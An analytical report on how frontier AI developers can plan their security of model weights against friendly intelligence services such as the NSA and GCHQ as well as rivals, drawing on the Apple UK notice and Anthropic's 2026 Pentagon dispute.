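A developer that leaves friendly states out of its plans can still have strong defenses, because a slow cable or a locked server room hinders the NSA as much as it hinders China's Ministry of State Security. But it usually hasn't made decisions about people and paperwork, such as who may accept a secret court order or whom to call if the FBI is a suspect. Most of these gaps would cost little to close, and many of the fixes would also help against rivals.

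### Who may accept a secret order?

Suppose two people with FBI badges arrive at a data center, hand the shift manager an order for a copy of "the model," and tell him not to discuss it. He doesn't know whether the order is genuine, whether "the model" means the weights or one customer's conversations, or whether he may call the company's lawyer. Under RAND's rules, he could not act alone, because several people, including a senior executive, must approve any full copy. But neither RAND nor the developers' published frameworks specify who checks the order before the executive signs.

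Britain's order to Apple shows how hard that check can be. In January 2025, the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, gave Apple a technical capability notice, which requires a company to build the means to hand over customers' data. The notice applied to iCloud users worldwide, according to Computer Weekly's *Home Office ‘backdoor’ seeks worldwide access to Apple iCloud users’ data*. This description comes from "assumed facts" that the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance, adopted so it could discuss the case openly without confirming that the notice existed. Officials would still have needed warrants for particular targets.

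The secrecy covered more than the text of the notice. Judges Singh and Johnson recorded in 2025 that the government had asked the tribunal to hide even "the bare details of the case", including who the parties were. When Apple withdrew its strongest backup encryption from Britain, the law would have prevented it from saying a notice was the reason, according to The Record. Computer Weekly reported that the tribunal received a letter asking for permission to discuss the notice with the US Congress, but said it had no power to grant it.

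The tribunal officially confirmed the notice only in November 2026. By then, the judges said, "anyone with even a passing interest" knew about it (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK can’t keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules*). The tribunal is not expected to hear arguments on whether the notice is lawful until 2027 (The News International, *UK tribunal confirms government order requiring access to Apple data*).

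The case shows that a company may have to respond to an ally's order for months or years while the law restricts whom it can consult. A developer that waits for an order before choosing its lawyer and briefing its board may no longer be able to speak freely to either. The notice concerned customers' data, so the case does not show that Britain could use the same power to get a model's weights.

A developer could choose three or four people in advance, such as its general counsel, its head of security and an outside lawyer with a security clearance. Any employee who received an order would pass it to this group and do nothing else. The group would call the court on a number it already had, then work out exactly what the order covered. The developer's lawyers could also ask whether the issuer has power over the site, whether the law covers weights, and whether officials followed the required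 procedure. Digitec's *iCloud backdoor* reports similar objections from Apple, which disputes Britain's power to order interception abroad and says the government did not consult it properly.

The main drawbacks would be legal fees and a few hours' delay. If the order survived any challenge, the company would hand over only what the order covered. The same check would catch a Chinese officer with a forged badge.

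### When the suspect receives the incident reports

Mitch and colleagues suggest that developers deal with a single federal agency, because people they interviewed found the number of government contacts confusing. Their candidates include the NSA and CISA, the civilian Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. In their example, developers report what they find to the chosen agency, which combines and anonymizes the reports and passes them to the intelligence community. This would work well against a Chinese phishing campaign, but if the intruder were the NSA, the report would probably reach the NSA whichever agency received it first.

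Clymer and colleagues ask developers to warn their "home governments" about catastrophic risks and name no other recipient. Neither proposal includes a contact outside the suspected agency. In the United States, that could be the agency's inspector general, who investigates misconduct inside it, or the congressional intelligence committees. A developer that suspected GCHQ could still go to the FBI. The developer would need to decide beforehand who makes that choice and how much evidence they need. It should also be able to deliver the report by hand, since any intruder, including a rival, might be reading its email.

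Such a plan could obstruct a lawful investigation. Suppose the FBI had a warrant to watch an engineer suspected of spying for China. If the company found the FBI's software and told its competitors, it might alert the engineer. The report should therefore go first to a small group with security clearances, who can ask the Justice Department whether a court approved the operation. If the department refused to answer, the company would have to decide whether to go to the inspector general or Congress. Even when the company suspects an agency, it should always file legally required reports on time, and it can send another copy elsewhere.

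This would take some lawyers' time and might cost the company some goodwill if the agency found out.

### Warnings that do not come from the suspect

Mitch and colleagues describe two ways for the government to share secret warnings. It can give security clearances to some of a developer's staff, or it can write "tearlines", short declassified versions that leave out how an agency got the information. Clearances allow fuller discussion, but a cleared security chief may then be unable to explain a threat to an uncleared chief executive.

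Either method could help a developer learn about Chinese or Iranian operations. American agencies have little reason to warn a company about their own operations, and may keep quiet about a close ally's. A developer can therefore infer little about what GCHQ is doing from a lack of warnings.

Other developers are one alternative source. Mitch and colleagues mention the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members share information about vulnerabilities and threats, and IT-ISAC, an information-sharing center for technology companies. The Trump administration's 2025 AI plan proposed a similar center for AI. Companies may be more willing to tell each other about an embarrassing break-in than to tell the government.

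Developers could share the address an attack came from, or a sample of the malware, without saying who they thought was responsible. A recipient could then block an NSA tool without accusing the NSA. But American developers may all be missing the same American operation, so a developer could also buy threat reports from security firms in several countries. Those firms may be close to their own governments, which is a reason to compare their reports.

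These sources cost money and take analysts' time, and Mitch and colleagues warn that too many reports can crowd out the useful ones. In a survey they cite, only 17 percent of security staff whose organizations used threat intelligence named sharing centers as their main source. A developer would therefore have to rely heavily on its own detection systems.

### Staff with ties to friendly services

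A security engineer at an American developer might once have worked for the NSA, still serve as a military reservist, or advise an agency part-time. A British colleague might have similar ties to GCHQ. The frameworks have many rules on insiders, but these tend to screen for foreign contacts or recommend vetting with government help. Mitch and colleagues suggest that the government could help screen developers' staff as it already screens transportation workers, but an agency would have little reason to disclose its own contacts.

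A simple rule would require everyone with access to the weights to say whether they currently work for any intelligence service, and to report any approach by one about the company. An employee who can't answer because of secrecy obligations could say so, and the company could then limit that person's access without demanding classified details or assuming disloyalty.

Past service should not disqualify anyone, since a security team needs people who know how capable states attack. It makes more sense to limit which roles former officers take. For example, a former NSA officer could investigate most incidents but would not lead an inquiry into a suspected NSA break-in.

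The rule that employees report every approach would also help against rivals, because employees wouldn't have to work out whether a supposed CIA recruiter is genuine.

### Weights in an allied country

American developers have good reasons to put data centers in allied countries, such as cheap power or faster service for local customers. Mitch and colleagues list planned foreign data centers among the information developers could share with the US government, because a new site may expose sensitive data. Their proposal does not cover what a developer should do if the host government sends an order or its police arrive at the site.

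Using a provider that meets France's cloud rules would not help if the order came from the host government, such as Britain for a data center near London. The developer could keep the long-term keys in its home country, so that staff in London could not unlock a stored copy of the model alone. But a running model has to be unlocked in the computer's memory, where the host government might reach it with a local order or a soldier who has the right equipment. The developer could go further and run only smaller models abroad.

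The Apple case suggests that moving data out of the country may not be enough. If the assumed facts are right, the January notice reached customers' data outside Britain because Apple did business in Britain. Apple disputes that the government has this power, and the tribunal has not yet decided.

A developer can also leave the country or withdraw a product, but this hurts its customers. Apple withdrew its Advanced Data Protection feature in February 2025, and British users still couldn't use it in November 2026, according to TechRadar's *'A victory for privacy:' UK forced to confirm Apple's encryption backdoor order*. To take model weights out of a country, a developer would have to delete every local copy and be able to prove it. It would have to do this before an order arrived, since destroying something after a court has demanded it could be a crime.

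An allied order is easier to plan for than a home order in one respect, because the developer's own government may help. According to City AM's *UK orders Apple to give access to encrypted iCloud backups*, the Trump administration objected to the January notice, and the Home Office issued a narrower one in September that covered only British users. A developer should therefore find out in advance whether it may tell Washington about a foreign order, since the Apple case suggests that it might not be allowed to.

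### Copies and access for government testers

Many safety proposals, including the continuous testing that Clymer and colleagues want, would give official testers deeper access to models. These proposals focus far more on what the government should learn about a model than on how the government should protect what it receives.

Under one option that Mitch and colleagues describe, a developer whose model handled Secret or Top Secret data would need security equivalent to SL5. It would make sense to ask the same of an agency that holds a copy of the model, since a Chinese intelligence service would attack whichever copy was easier to steal.

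The simplest fix is to give testers only the access that a test needs. They can often find out whether a model will help someone make a weapon by asking it questions over a network. They might use a machine inside the developer's building to test whether someone could remove the model's safeguards by training it further. They need their own copy only if neither arrangement is good enough, for instance because the questions are classified. A contract could then limit who uses the copy, require the agency to report a theft, and set a date for deletion. The developer would have trouble checking that an agency had deleted a copy from a classified machine, although an employee with a security clearance might be able to watch the deletion.

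A serious objection is that restrictions like these could also obstruct lawful oversight. A company might call a test a security risk because it expected to fail. Delay could also be dangerous if models were improving quickly inside the company, a situation that worries Clymer and colleagues. The developer should therefore agree with the testers on types of access before any dispute, and an outside referee could decide when a test really needs a copy of the model. Agreeing in advance could even speed up an inspection. Some tests will still take longer or reveal less than if the agency had the whole model.

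### When a friendly state turns hostile

At the start of 2026, Anthropic was about as close to its home government as an AI developer could be. It held a $200 million Pentagon contract, according to The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department) that Anthropic was also the first frontier AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks.

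In that statement, published on February 26, Amodei refused to drop the company's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. The next day, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. Hegseth formally designated the company a security risk on March 3, and the department ordered Anthropic's products removed from its systems within 180 days.

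According to Quartz (2026), the government used two laws designed to protect its systems from foreign adversaries, and had never before given an American company this designation. One law covers sabotage or subversion by "an adversary". In August, a federal court in California set aside the designation under that law because Anthropic had enforced its contract terms in good faith. The other law covers "any person" who might manipulate a product. In September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion under that law by two votes to one. It considered what a supplier does to a product, not the supplier's motives. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) reported that Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reported that the government opposed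 the request in November.

The government wanted to use Anthropic's models with fewer restrictions, and later it wanted to get rid of them. Nothing in these accounts suggests that it tried to take the weights. But its attitude to the company changed completely in a week, and a threat model that listed only "foreign adversaries" would not have reflected that change.

A developer could list events that would make it review a government's access, such as a public threat to compel the company, the end of a major contract, or a new law on seizing technology. Staff would then check which officials had accounts, badges or copies, and which employees still worked on government systems. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic offered to keep supplying its models and engineering support during the transition. This was reasonable, since the military was using the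 models in combat operations. But it also meant that people on both sides would keep their access when trust was lowest and a prepared list would be most useful.

The review would take a few days a year. The larger risk is that an official reads the plan and takes offense. Amodei had to apologize for a leaked internal post written on the day of the announcements, so a developer should assume that its plan could leak too. The plan could refer to "any government with access" and apply the same rules to every such government.

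A prepared company can limit what it loses to its own state's threats, overly broad demands and secret break-ins, though it can't hold out against soldiers or orders that the courts uphold. Anthropic's experience partly contradicts the view that preparing is pointless because no company can resist its own state. It refused the government's contract terms, and the appeals court noted that the company's valuation had reportedly passed $900 billion since the exclusion. A smaller company might not have survived losing the government as a customer. Suppliers are also normally free to refuse contract terms, whereas refusing a valid court order would be illegal.

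### One break-in, three suspects

An American developer keeps its model weights in Texas and near London. On a Monday morning, an engineer notices that someone read from the key servers, which store the keys that unlock the weights, using the account of an administrator who was asleep at the time.

The first few hours should be the same whoever is responsible. The team closes the account, saves the logs where no single administrator can change them, and checks whether any large files have left either site. It also checks whether the intrusion was an authorized test. If the government ran regular test break-ins, as Nevo has proposed, a real one might look like a test, so somebody at the company needs a reliable way to confirm each test. The team then replaces the keys. New keys will not protect an encrypted copy the thief already has, so the team also has to find out whether any old backups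 are missing.

After that, the response depends on the suspect.

| Step | China's Ministry of State Security | GCHQ | NSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look for a legal order | Unnecessary, since a Chinese order would have no force at either site | Ask the London lawyer and the data center's owner, who may not be free to answer | Ask the people who handle American orders, and any supplier that could have received one |
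| Get help | FBI, CISA or NSA | FBI or CISA, if they are willing to investigate an ally | A private security firm and a cleared lawyer, then an inspector general or Congress |
| Warn others | Other developers and both governments | Other developers and the US government | Other developers, if no secrecy order applies |
| Protect the remaining weights | Repair both sites | Consider removing the weights from London | Repair both sites, with no clearly safer place to move |
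| Where published plans stop | They cover most of the response | When a British order appears, or when US agencies decline to act | At the first call to the US government |

If the developer suspects China, it can follow nearly all of the existing advice. The FBI has experience with such cases, and the NSA may recognize the attacker's tools.

If the suspect is GCHQ, the advice works only until political or legal problems arise. The London data center's owner may have helped British officials under a secret order, in which case the developer has a legal problem as well as a break-in. The US government might put pressure on the British government, as it did for Apple, or it might value the intelligence relationship more than one company's complaint.

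If the suspect is the NSA, the published plans cover only the first steps of a response. RAND's SL4 advice directs the developer to the FBI, and the single agency that Mitch and colleagues recommend might be the NSA itself. After that, the developer has to improvise unless it has already chosen a lawyer and another place to report.

The team would rarely know on Monday morning who the attacker was. It might find a Chinese tool that someone else had copied, or an American flaw that a Chinese group had discovered. Waiting for proof before calling the FBI would be a mistake, because a rival is the more likely culprit and early help is valuable.

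The team could send the FBI the suspicious addresses and software immediately, but hold back the full network map and the list of staff with access until investigators showed they needed them. The company would then get most of the FBI's help while revealing little about its remaining defenses. But if the NSA were responsible, it might still learn that the company had noticed the intrusion, and could erase its traces.

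### Which measures are worth the money?

Friendly intelligence services are less likely attackers than some others, which is a good argument against spending first on expensive defenses that work only against them. But many of the measures in the next table would also make a Chinese operation harder.

| Measure | Benefit against rivals | Benefit against friendly states | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
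| Named people check every legal order | Catches forged orders | Limits what a real order takes | Legal fees and delay |
| Developers share technical signs of attack | Speeds up detection | Gives warnings that agencies might withhold | Analysts' time |
| Staff report approaches by any intelligence service | Catches recruiters, including impostors | Covers the CIA and GCHQ | Some awkward conversations |
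| Long-term keys stay outside the allied country | Protects stored copies if a rival breaks into the site | Protects stored copies from the host government | Slower repairs |
| Testers get only the access they need | Leaves fewer copies to steal | Keeps the developer in control | Some weaker tests |
| Incident reports can go to someone outside the suspected agency | Little | Keeps the suspect from controlling the inquiry | Legal fees and possible ill will |
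| Certain events trigger a review of a government's access | Little, if rivals have no access | Catches a change in the relationship | A few days a year |
| Nobody leads an inquiry into a former employer | Little | Reduces conflicts of interest | Fewer experts to choose from |

The last three rows are useful mainly against friendly states and are among the cheapest. Suppose losing its weights would cost a developer $1 billion. A measure that costs $100,000 a year is worthwhile if it lowers the yearly chance of that loss by at least one in 10,000. A measure that costs $50 million a year would have to lower it by at least 5 percentage points. A developer that thinks theft by the NSA or GCHQ is very unlikely could still justify paying a lawyer to prepare for it, but not building a separate data center.
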